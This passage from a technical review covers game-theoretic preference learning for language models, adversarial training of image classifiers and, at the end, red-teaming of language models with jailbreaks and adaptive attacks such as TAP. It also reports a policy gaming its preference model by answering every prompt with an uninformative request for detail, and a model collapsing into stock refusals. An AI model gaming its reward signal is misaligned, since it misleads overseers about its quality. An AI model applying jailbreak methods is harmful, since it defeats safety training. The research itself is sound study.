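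Fresh answers alone can produce gains of this size. Swamy and colleagues' online DPO led by 10 to 12 points without a response term, while DPR led by about 8 points on the two larger models. Tang and colleagues' online method cannot have contained the term either, since an offline learner reproduced its updates from the saved data. The tasks and models differ, so the response term may still have contributed to DPR's gains, but these figures give no reason to think it was needed.

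DPP is harder to explain because its new answers come with no outside labels. Suppose the policy predicts that A beats B with probability p and draws the label from this prediction. The label then contains no new information, so the ordinary DPO gradients for the two possible labels cancel on average. But the label term averages p(1 − p)m times the gradient of m, where m is the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it pushes the policy further towards the answer it already ranks higher.

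This can still improve a policy that ranks answers better than it generates them. Swamy and colleagues found that using a DPO model's implicit reward to choose the best of several answers from a DPO policy raised the win rate. DPP may therefore help by making the policy's answers match the preferences it has already learned more consistently. The label term could do this without the response term, and it would reinforce the policy's mistakes in the same way.

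The demonstration code in the SAIL paper divides the response term by the log-probability of the answer, a step that is not in the derivation. Log-probabilities are negative, so this reverses the term's sign, and for an answer with a log-probability of −200 it also makes the term 200 times smaller. If the experiments used this code, they did not test the response term as derived.

In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed SAIL's objective for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from a normalising constant. Their guarantee that the objective is concave, and so has no inferior local optima, holds only close to the starting model, where β times the distance moved is below about 0.17. To extend the guarantee, they added a second KL penalty, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of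 the policy's. When they compared the methods on the same language models that Ding and colleagues had used, they found a smaller advantage for SAIL.

| Model and dataset | DPO wins (ties) | SAIL wins (ties) | SAIL with second penalty, wins (ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 26% (14%) | 29% (0%) | 43% (6%) |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, UltraFeedback | 0% (7%) | 1% (8%) | 3% (18%) |
| Phi-3, UltraFeedback | 11% (15%) | 15% (60%) | 30% (40%) |
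| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 22% (24%) | 23% (29%) | 34% (29%) |

SAIL's win rate was only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than DPO's. Its advantage on Phi-3 is larger than the win rates suggest, because DPO lost 74 per cent of comparisons there and SAIL lost 25 per cent. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, SAIL no longer leads if each tie counts as half a win. The second penalty raised the win rate in every row, by 2 to 15 percentage points.

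Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit of this penalty to a better-shaped objective. The penalty also directly discourages the policy from abandoning answers that the reference model gives. In the three-answer example, the penalty is 0.29 if C keeps its probability of 33 per cent and 2.27 if C rises to 98 per cent. Part of the improvement may therefore come from restoring a constraint that the DPO loss lacks. Developers could also add this constraint to offline training without generating new answers.

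## Cyclic preferences: a Nash or a Stackelberg policy

The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO and SAIL assumes that people's preferences form a consistent ranking of the answers. But a group's majority preferences may be cyclic even if every member ranks the answers consistently, a paradox Condorcet described in 1785. When this happens, a policy has no single best answer to learn. One approach is to train two policies against each other, and the result depends on whether one policy sees the other's answer before it replies.

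### Three groups and a cycle

Suppose that three groups of people rank three answers as follows.

| Group | Ranking | Share, even example | Share, uneven example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1/3 | 45% |
| 2 | B, C, A | 1/3 | 30% |
| 3 | C, A, B | 1/3 | 25% |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. In the even example, each of these majorities is two thirds. In the uneven example, A beats B with 70 per cent, B beats C with 75 per cent, and C beats A with 55 per cent. The majorities form a cycle whenever every group is smaller than half the population.

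*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) uses these three groups to compare RLHF with two game-based methods. A reward model must rank the answers, so the result depends on which pairs people compared. If the groups are equal and people compare only A with B and B with C, A scores log 2 (about 0.69) higher than B, and B scores log 2 higher than C. The model then predicts that 80 per cent of people prefer A to C, although only a third do. If people instead skip the comparison of A with B, B gets the highest score, and if they skip B with C, C does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this forced consistency the decisive disadvantage of models that derive preferences from scores.

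Balancing the data, with equal numbers of all three comparisons, reduces the problem. In the even example, every answer then gets the same score, so the policy stays at the reference model. In the uneven example, A gets the highest score because it wins 57.5 per cent of its comparisons overall.

### A policy that no rival beats on average

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't use scores. The method, NLHF, uses a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that people prefer the first to the second. Two policies each write an answer without seeing the other's, and each policy's objective is to write the one that people prefer. The goal of training is to find the Nash equilibrium of this game.

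The game is symmetric, so both players use the same policy at equilibrium. That policy wins half the time against itself, and no other policy does better against it. Cai and colleagues point out that, without a KL penalty, it therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. In the even example, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. In the uneven example, it gives A 50 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C 40 per cent, and each answer wins exactly half the time against this mixture.

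Training has to let the opponent adapt. IPO keeps the opponent fixed, so it is a follower that never responds to the policy. If the opponent always gives A, the policy learns to give C, which loses to B. If the two policies instead take turns best-responding to each other, they go around the cycle forever.

The algorithm Nash-MD avoids this by training the policy against a mixture of its current and initial versions. Munos and colleagues prove that the policy itself, not just its average over training, converges to the equilibrium if it stores a separate probability for every answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies parametrised policies, which are closer to real language models. It proves convergence for simple self-play, which is equivalent to an online version of IPO, but finds a possible stability problem. To address this, it splits training into stages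 and penalises the policy for moving far from where the previous stage ended.

### When the follower sees the answer

In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), the leader policy writes an answer first, then the follower policy reads it and writes another that people should prefer. The leader tries to write an answer that still compares well with the follower's. In the uneven example, the leader has three options.

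| Leader's answer | Follower's reply | Share who prefer the leader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 45% |
| B | A | 30% |
| C | B | 25% |

The leader chooses A and secures 45 per cent, the size of the group that ranks A first. By the same rule, it can secure only a third in the even example. The Nash policy secures half in both examples.

The leader does worse because the follower sees its actual answer. In the usual Stackelberg game, such as the one Conitzer and Sandholm analyse, the follower knows the leader's probabilities but not which action is drawn. A leader in that game could secure half by committing to the Nash mixture, but no more, because the follower could copy any mixture it chose. Moving first would therefore neither help nor hurt, and the usual Stackelberg solution would be the Nash policy.

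The leader also has no reason to randomise when the follower sees the answer before choosing. A lottery over answers earns the average of what each would earn separately, which cannot exceed what the best one earns. In the two-by-two game, the row player gained from a lottery only because the column player had to choose before seeing the result.

Pásztor and colleagues consider a predictable answer an advantage where users need consistency. But a policy that always gives A always gives group 2, the minority, its least preferred answer. The Nash policy gives group 2 that answer only half the time, although overall it gives people their least preferred answer more often (35.5 against 30 per cent).

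### Training the leader and follower

With a KL penalty of weight τ on the follower, the formula behind DPO also gives the follower's best response. The reward for a reply y′ is the probability p(y′ ≻ y) that people prefer it to the leader's answer y:

ω*(y′ | y) = ω_ref(y′ | y) exp(p(y′ ≻ y)/τ) / Z(y),

where ω_ref is the follower's reference model and Z(y) is again the normalising sum. In the even example, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the follower replies to A with C 82 per cent of the time.

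The leader's policy does not appear in this formula. If the leader gives A more often, the best reply to A stays the same, so the response term is zero. Developers could in principle train the follower on every possible answer, freeze it, and then train the leader by ordinary RLHF. The leader's reward for an answer would be the answer's chance of beating the follower's revision, plus the follower's KL cost. Pásztor and colleagues leave that cost out when they derive the leader's solution, but the reduction to ordinary RLHF works either way. SLHF therefore does assign each answer a score, but the score does not depend on which pairs people happened to compare.

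Training a follower on every possible text is impossible, so their algorithm, StackelbergGDA, trains both players together. At each step:

1. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower reads the answer and writes a revision.
2. The preference model estimates the probability p that people prefer the leader's answer.
3. The leader's parameters move to increase p and the follower's move to reduce it, with KL penalties on both.

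The follower learns κ times as fast as the leader so that it can keep up. It trains only on answers the leader gives, so an unfamiliar answer can appear to be a safe choice for the leader only because the follower has not yet learned to improve on it.

For policies that store separate probabilities, the average policy over training is guaranteed to converge to the equilibrium, but the final policy is not. The version for language models uses one network for both roles to save memory. The follower's prompt contains the first answer and an instruction to improve it, and κ becomes a weight on the follower's part of the loss. Each update then changes both players, so the convergence result does not apply.

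### What a revision is worth

Pásztor and colleagues argue that the follower is useful after training because one user's taste differs from the population's. Suppose the groups are equal in size and a user from group 1 keeps requesting answers until A appears. The Nash policy produces A within two attempts 56 per cent of the time and within three attempts 70 per cent of the time. With SLHF, the follower revises each answer in turn and moves around the cycle, which raises these figures to 67 and 100 per cent. The follower does better here because it never repeats an answer before giving all three, so a uniform policy that avoided repeats would do equally well.

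If the user sees only the revision, the benefit is less clear. In the uneven example, the leader gives A and the follower changes it to C. Most people prefer C to A, but C loses more heavily to its strongest rival than any other answer does. A and C each win exactly half the time against the Nash policy.

### Experiments with small models

The main experiments used HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Pásztor and colleagues fitted a reward model to each quality, counting simpler and shorter answers as better. For every pair of answers, they set the probability that one is preferred to the other as the share of the five models that scored it higher.

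For 57 per cent of prompts, these votes produced at least one cycle among 20 answers. Some of these cycles may come from treating qualities as voters, as in Chen and colleagues' computations. Four of the five reward models were also only 59 to 65 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons.

The baselines were RLOO, an RLHF method, and Nash-MD-PG, a version of Nash-MD for neural networks. All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family. The table shows average preference scores from the five votes.

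| Model size | Leader against Nash | Follower against Nash | Follower against its own leader | Follower against RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 65.6% |
| 1.5B | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% | 82.5% |
| 3B | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% | 79.9% |

At the smallest size, the leader alone matches the Nash policy, and the gain comes from the follower's revision. At the larger sizes, the leader clearly loses to the Nash policy, and the revision only brings SLHF back to a tie, even though SLHF trained for 2,000 steps and the Nash policy for 1,500. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that adjusting κ could narrow the gap at 1.5B but might weaken the follower, and report that the 3B leader was still improving when training stopped.

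An exact Nash policy would not lose on average to any rival, so the follower's 59.4 per cent win rate at the smallest model size is not evidence for the Stackelberg equilibrium over the Nash equilibrium. The exception is that, with a KL penalty, a Nash policy can lose to a rival that moves further from the reference model. But at the experiment's penalty weight of 0.001, the follower's KL divergence would have to be at least 94 higher than the Nash policy's to explain this result. More likely, the trained Nash policy had not reached equilibrium, or a small network writes better answers in two passes than in one.

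The wins over RLOO are also weak evidence about RLHF in general, because the 0.5B RLOO model had collapsed into a stock refusal to discuss politics. SLHF could exploit the preference model too. With κ = 1, the 1.5B leader beat its starting model 85 per cent of the time by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail. Such failures suggest that sequential games could also be used to search for errors in the preference model.

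### Equal computation at inference

The follower's win rates do not come from comparisons with equal computation, because its answer takes two generations and the other model's takes one. In a separate test, Pásztor and colleagues gave every 0.5B model a second turn with the same instruction to improve the previous answer. The Nash policy's revision beat its first answer 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for SLHF. When the SLHF follower revised the Nash policy's answers, its revisions won 60 per cent of the time. A second turn is therefore not enough by itself, and training the model to revise makes a difference.

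Another test took the same number of answers from each method and from the untrained 0.5B model. For each quality, it compared each method's best answer with the untrained model's best.

| Answers per method | RLOO | Nash | SLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 46.4% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 33.8% | 71.8% | 76.5% |

With two answers each, SLHF leads the Nash policy by 5.5 percentage points. This is the fairest comparison, but it is indirect, because each method is compared with the untrained model. The follower also processes a longer prompt, and the test covers only the smallest model and assumes that something can pick out the best answer. At 1.5B and 3B, SLHF needed two generations to tie with one from the Nash policy, so the Nash policy could well be ahead if both had the same number of generations.

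### A larger model

Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that the Tülu 3 project had fine-tuned on example answers, and had a 70-billion-parameter model judge pairs of answers during training. They compared the result with the project's DPO model, which started from the same fine-tuned model but learned from answers and judgements by stronger models. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to judge answers and can correct for GPT-4's bias towards long ones. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

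| Model | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| SLHF leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| SLHF follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

SLHF greatly improves on the starting model, but its advantage over DPO depends on the length correction. Revision also lowers the model's accuracy at following precise instructions by almost 10 points. The revision prompt seems to cause much of this loss, since the starting model's accuracy also falls, to 59.9 per cent, when it acts as the follower. The experiment has no Nash baseline, so it cannot show which equilibrium works better at this model size.

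### A worst-case distribution as the follower

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses scarce and noisy labels rather than cycles, using Stackelberg game preference optimisation (SGPO). The policy is the leader, as in SLHF, but the follower chooses a distribution of preferences instead of writing answers. It chooses the distribution that is worst for the policy within a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the training distribution. This ball contains every distribution reachable by moving probability an average distance of at most ε.

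Randomising can help the leader again because this follower responds to the whole policy, not to a single answer. Suppose 60 per cent of labels favour A over B, but the true share could be 15 points higher or lower. A policy that always gives A provides the preferred answer between 45 and 75 per cent of the time. An even mixture does so 50 per cent of the time whatever the true share is, so it has the better worst case. If the share could be off by only 5 points, always giving A would be better.

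Chu and colleagues prove that SGPO's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, is at most proportional to ε for any distribution in the ball. They contrast this with DPO, whose regret grows linearly with the mismatch between the training and true preferences. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because SGPO's bound is also linear and applies only if the designer has chosen a ball large enough to contain the true preferences.

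The practical algorithm starts from 2,000 human preferences from UltraFeedback, a thirtieth of the dataset's labels. In each round the policy labels new pairs of answers itself, and an adversary gives more weight to the pairs on which the policy does worst. The adversary is a weakened follower because it can only reweight existing pairs, while the ball also includes distributions over other pairs. After at most three rounds, the GPT-4 win rate was 35.8 per cent for Mistral-7B and 40.1 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These figures show that a small set of human labels can produce good results, but they do not separate the adversary's contribution from that of the new answers, which alone produced large gains in Swamy and colleagues' experiments.

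## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. To prevent this, developers use an attacker to alter each training image and train the classifier on the results. Like the adversary in SGPO, the attacker searches for the worst case near the training data, but it alters images instead of preferences. The classifier is the leader and the attacker is the follower, because the attacker has access to the classifier's weights and adapts to them. Researchers have studied this game on the same small datasets for about a decade, so what is lost by simplifying the follower is easier to measure here than in RLHF.

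### Training on attacked images

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gave the objective its standard form. The classifier's problem is to

minimise E[max ℓ(θ, δ)] over θ, with the maximum taken over the changes δ in a set S.

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, ℓ(θ, δ) is its loss on an image after the change δ, and E averages over the training images. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is −log p if the classifier gives the correct label probability p. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written as ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under attack.

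The game is zero-sum, and the set S of allowed perturbations does not depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem therefore lets developers find the attack, treat it as a constant, and train on the attacked images alone, provided the attack comes close to maximizing the loss.

No known method is guaranteed to find the worst-case change to an image for a large neural network. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the total change to the limit. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example where PGD can get stuck. The loss is max(δ, 0)², with δ between −1 and 1. The worst case is δ = 1, but the slope at δ = 0 is zero, so an attack that starts from the unaltered image never moves.

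PGD usually does much better than this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, although it cannot rule out rare, higher peaks. Training against PGD gave a robust accuracy of 46 per cent on CIFAR-10.

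In the same experiment, the peaks were far apart and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Peaks of nearly equal height are more of a problem for the assumption of a unique maximiser than for the requirement that the attack be near-optimal.

### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Every PGD step requires another gradient computation, so a seven-step attack makes training several times slower. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step, moving each colour value as far as the attack allows in the direction of the gradient's sign. This gives the worst-case perturbation if the loss is linear in the input.

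Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that FGSM, which many researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, could nearly match PGD if it started from a random point within the perturbation limit. They tested the trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 using a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

| Attack during training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Training time |
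|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, as Wong and colleagues named it. The classifier becomes fairly robust, then loses its robustness to PGD within a few epochs (passes through the training data). It still resists the one-step attack, so the failure doesn't show in the training loss.

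A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let t measure how far the attacker moves along its chosen direction, from 0 for the original image to 1 for the full permitted change, and suppose the loss is 4t(1 − t). A one-step attack jumps to t = 1, where the loss is zero. PGD with steps of 1/4 stops at t = 1/2, where the loss is 1. A classifier trained only on the end point therefore has zero training loss but still fails at t = 1/2. Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in real classifiers. After a collapse, successful PGD attacks changed more colour values by only part of the permitted amount.

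The one-step attack can even make images easier to classify. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier with FGSM. The trained classifier correctly labelled 94 per cent of images after a one-step attack but only 75 per cent of unaltered images. It labelled none correctly after an attack with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

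Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by exposing the classifier to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) proposed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that they help by making the changes smaller on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. The results in the table fit this second explanation. If the gradient's sign is unrelated to the random start, the total change to a colour value averages 75 per cent of the limit with a step of 8/255 and 86 per cent with a step of 10/255. A step of 16/255 always reaches the limit, as does a step of 8/255 from the original image, and both of these runs collapsed.

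A random start does not remove the problem. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got robust accuracy of 22.2 per cent with random-start FGSM and 30.7 per cent with ten-step PGD. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that in longer training runs a random start only postponed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Developers can limit the damage by testing the classifier with a stronger attack than the one they use for training. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one batch of images after each epoch and stopped training when robust accuracy suddenly fell. With this check, the two runs that had failed reached robust accuracies of 38.9 and 40.4 per cent, although accuracy on unattacked images fell to about 71 per cent.

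### What happens during the collapse

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the collapse using checkpoints of a classifier saved every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two successive checkpoints, robust accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step and PGD attacks fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer targeted the classifier's weaknesses.

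Pan also evaluated classifiers along straight lines between the collapsed weights and a running average of earlier weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level, but robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77 per cent of its starting value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does almost nothing to bring them back.

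Two other explanations focus on what the classifier learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the one-step change to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that the classifier learns to associate with particular labels. This would explain why some classifiers do better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the classifier forgets features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Both explanations are compatible with Pan's, because the classifier could acquire a trigger or lose shared features through weight drift. None of the three explanations establishes what starts the process.

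*SORA* (2026) groups the many proposed remedies by strategy, including random noise, regularisation and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on a validation set falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this remedy, and none of four collapsed with it. But the reset occurred in only one of the four runs where it was enabled, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. The reset cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts there too.

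### Differentiating through the attack

In the zero-sum example with quadratic losses, differentiating through a weakened follower's step recovered part of what was lost. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to one-step attacks in a method called Fast-BAT (fast bilevel adversarial training).

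They first identified the problem that a one-step attack solves exactly. Let z be the attack's starting point, s the sign of the gradient of the attacker's loss at z, and 1/λ the step size. The attacker then minimises

(δ − z)ᵀs + (λ/2)‖δ − z‖²

within the permitted limits, where its own loss is the negative of the classifier's. The solution is z − s/λ, clipped to the limits. A small change in the classifier's weights leaves almost every sign unchanged, so this attack has no response term except at isolated points. Ordinary one-step training therefore already uses the correct gradient for this simplified game. The difficulty is that the game differs from the one the classifier will face.

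Fast-BAT replaces the sign s with the gradient g itself, so the attack changes smoothly with the weights. If a colour value is strictly within its limits, its response to the weights is approximately

dδ*/dθ = −(1/λ) ∂g/∂θ.

If the perturbation is at a limit, the attacker's response is zero. The formula ignores the curvature of the attacker's loss. Including the curvature raised robust accuracy against PGD only from 48.8 to 49.1 per cent and made training about a third slower.

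Zhang and colleagues compared Fast-BAT with random-start FGSM, seven-step PGD and gradient alignment. Gradient alignment, a method by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises the classifier if the loss gradient changes direction between an image and a random point nearby. The robust accuracies below are against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

| Training | No attack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | No attack, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | Minutes |
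|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 82.4% | 41.9% | 44.2% | 12.5% | 7.7 |
| Gradient alignment | 79.7% | 43.2% | 58.3% | 18.0% | 25.1 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0% | 45.2% | 68.2% | 18.8% | 20.5 |
| Seven-step PGD | 81.4% | 47.1% | 61.6% | 23.0% | 121.5 |

Fast-BAT closes about 60 per cent of the gap in robust accuracy between FGSM and seven-step PGD, in a sixth of PGD's training time. At ε = 16/255 it also keeps much more accuracy on unaltered images than the other fast methods.

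It is less clear that the response term produces these gains. Zhang and colleagues argue that the term matters even when both players share the same loss, because the attacker's limits prevent its gradient from reaching zero. But at an exact maximum, each colour value is either within its limits, where its gradient is zero, or held at a limit, where small changes in the weights do not move it. The response term is zero in both cases, as Danskin's theorem implies. In Fast-BAT it can be nonzero because the attack is approximate.

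The method also gives the response term very little weight. Following the bilevel gradient would require the same learning rate for the direct and response terms, but with the published settings the response term's rate is only about 0.5 per cent of the direct term's at ε = 8/255, and 1 per cent at 16/255.

Fast-BAT also changes the attack by not taking the sign of the gradient and by choosing the starting point with an extra gradient step. An ordinary two-step attack gave no improvement over FGSM at ε = 8/255, but at 16/255 it reached 15.4 per cent, a gain over FGSM almost half as large as Fast-BAT's. When Fast-BAT used a uniformly random starting point instead, it suffered catastrophic overfitting despite the response term.

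The published tests do not compare training with and without the response term, which would settle how much the term contributes. The closest test varies the term's learning rate. However, three of its four results are identical to those in a separate test of attack step sizes, in which the learning rate and the step size changed together, so it does not isolate the term's effect.

### An attack that raises the loss without causing an error

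A stronger optimiser does not help if the attacker has the wrong objective. Robey and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training has this problem, because the attacker maximises cross-entropy when its aim is to cause a wrong label.

Whether a label is right or wrong is all-or-nothing and gives no useful gradient, so developers use cross-entropy as the objective for both the classifier and the attacker. This is sound for the classifier, because when a label is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A classifier that keeps its loss below 0.69 on every image therefore makes no errors. But an attacker can raise the loss far above 0.69 without causing an error.

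Suppose an attacker can choose between two changes to an image with three possible labels.

| Change | Correct class | Wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Label | Best wrong score minus correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 33%, 33% | 1.08 | Correct | −0.03 |
| B | 49% | 51%, 0% | 0.71 | Wrong | +0.04 |

The attacker chooses A, which has the higher loss but is harmless. Training on A does not correct the error that B would cause.

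Robey and colleagues also give an example with an actual classifier. An image consists of two numbers, (x₁, x₂), and the scores for the three classes are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The original image is (0, −1), its correct class is the first, and the attacker can move it a distance of up to 0.8. To maximise cross-entropy, the attacker moves the image to (0, −0.2). The correct class then has a probability of 38 per cent and the others 31 per cent each, so the image is still classified correctly, with a loss of 0.97. Moving it diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives the third class 45 per cent and the correct class 40 per cent, which causes an error even though the loss is only 0.92. Raising all the wrong classes together increases cross-entropy, but an error requires only one of them to overtake the correct class.

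This problem does not arise with only two classes, because the predicted label is wrong exactly when the correct class has a probability below 1/2. The attack that lowers this probability most will therefore cause an error if any attack can.

### Giving the attacker its own objective

In Robey and colleagues' method, the classifier still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker maximises the negative margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The negative margin, shown in the last column of the table, is positive only for change B, so this attacker chooses B. If the attacker finds the true maximum, it either causes an error or establishes that no permitted change can cause one.

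Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, it runs gradient steps that raise that class's score relative to the correct one.
2. It compares the resulting margins and keeps the change with the highest.

BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, it runs nine attacks per image instead of one.

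With the changed objective, the game is no longer zero-sum, so Danskin's theorem does not in general justify leaving out the response term. The term can still be left out with two classes, because cross-entropy is then a function of the margin alone. With more classes, cross-entropy also depends on scores that the attacker ignores, so the response term may not be zero. BETA-AT uses only the direct term. Leaving out the response term may matter little when most colour values are at their limits, because those values do not respond to small changes in the weights, but Robey and colleagues do not measure the effect.

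They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested both the best checkpoint, chosen on a validation set, and the last one. The number after each method's name is how many attack steps it used during training.

| Training | No attack, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
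| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA-AT's clearest benefit appears at the end of training. Classifiers trained with PGD usually suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then gradually declines. Catastrophic overfitting is a different problem, which is sudden and leaves almost no robustness. Robust accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points between the best and last checkpoints with PGD training, and by 0.2 with ten-step BETA-AT. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective.

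The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. PGD training lost only 1.7 points when measured with APGD. Its last checkpoint also did better against APGD than against 40-step PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain. Developers can avoid most of the decline by keeping the best checkpoint. When they do, ten-step BETA-AT has no advantage in robust accuracy, although it is 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. The 20-step version is slightly more robust, but it runs nine attacks, each twice as long as the single attack in ordinary training.

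BETA is more convincing as a way to test classifiers. Robey and colleagues ran it on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models at the time. Its estimates of robust accuracy were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times as fast. For the strongest model, a large network from 2023, BETA gave 70.78 per cent and AutoAttack 70.69. The targeted version of APGD, which also attacks one wrong class at a time, gave 70.75 per cent. The advantage therefore seems to come from targeting each class separately, which AutoAttack already did, more than from anything specific to BETA.

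### Robust accuracy in 2026

By November 2026, the best fast methods nearly matched multi-step training on small networks. The table gives robust accuracy against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 from Pan's comparison, in which LIET is the strongest earlier fast method. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder datasets, with 100 and 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
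| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| FGSM-PCO | 48.5% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |

Pan's method took about half as long as PGD training. FGSM-PCO, a 2024 method developed from a bilevel formulation, is competitive only on CIFAR-10. The comparison does not include Fast-BAT or BETA-AT.

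Averaging the weights during PGD training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 6 points without giving the attacker a new objective or restoring a response term. The gain is larger than BETA-AT's over PGD when both are compared at their best checkpoints, and it makes it harder to attribute most of the remaining weakness to the attacker's objective. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* instead attributes robust overfitting to a more gradual form of the loss of shared features that it finds in catastrophic overfitting.

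## Red-teaming language models with fixed and trained attackers

Developers red-team a language model by attacking it themselves to find its weaknesses. They mostly look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. As with image classifiers, the developer commits first by releasing a model, and attackers then adapt to it. But an image attacker changes each pixel by at most a few colour values, while a jailbreak can be any text, so a search can cover only a tiny part of the possible attacks.

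### A low success rate on a fixed set

Safety training often uses a fixed set of attack prompts, which makes the attacker a frozen follower. A low attack success rate on that set can mislead in the same way as the leader's apparent loss of zero in the quadratic example. Suppose a trained model resists every prompt in the set, but each new kind of prompt works 10 per cent of the time. The measured success rate is zero, yet an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts with new kinds of prompt has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

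Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, found such a gap in a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one network plays both attacker and defender. HarmBench, a standard benchmark, includes attacks that its developers prepared against other models. These succeeded 14.9 per cent of the time, while TAP, an automated attack that adapts to its target, succeeded 34.5 per cent.

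### Three systems with a trained attacker

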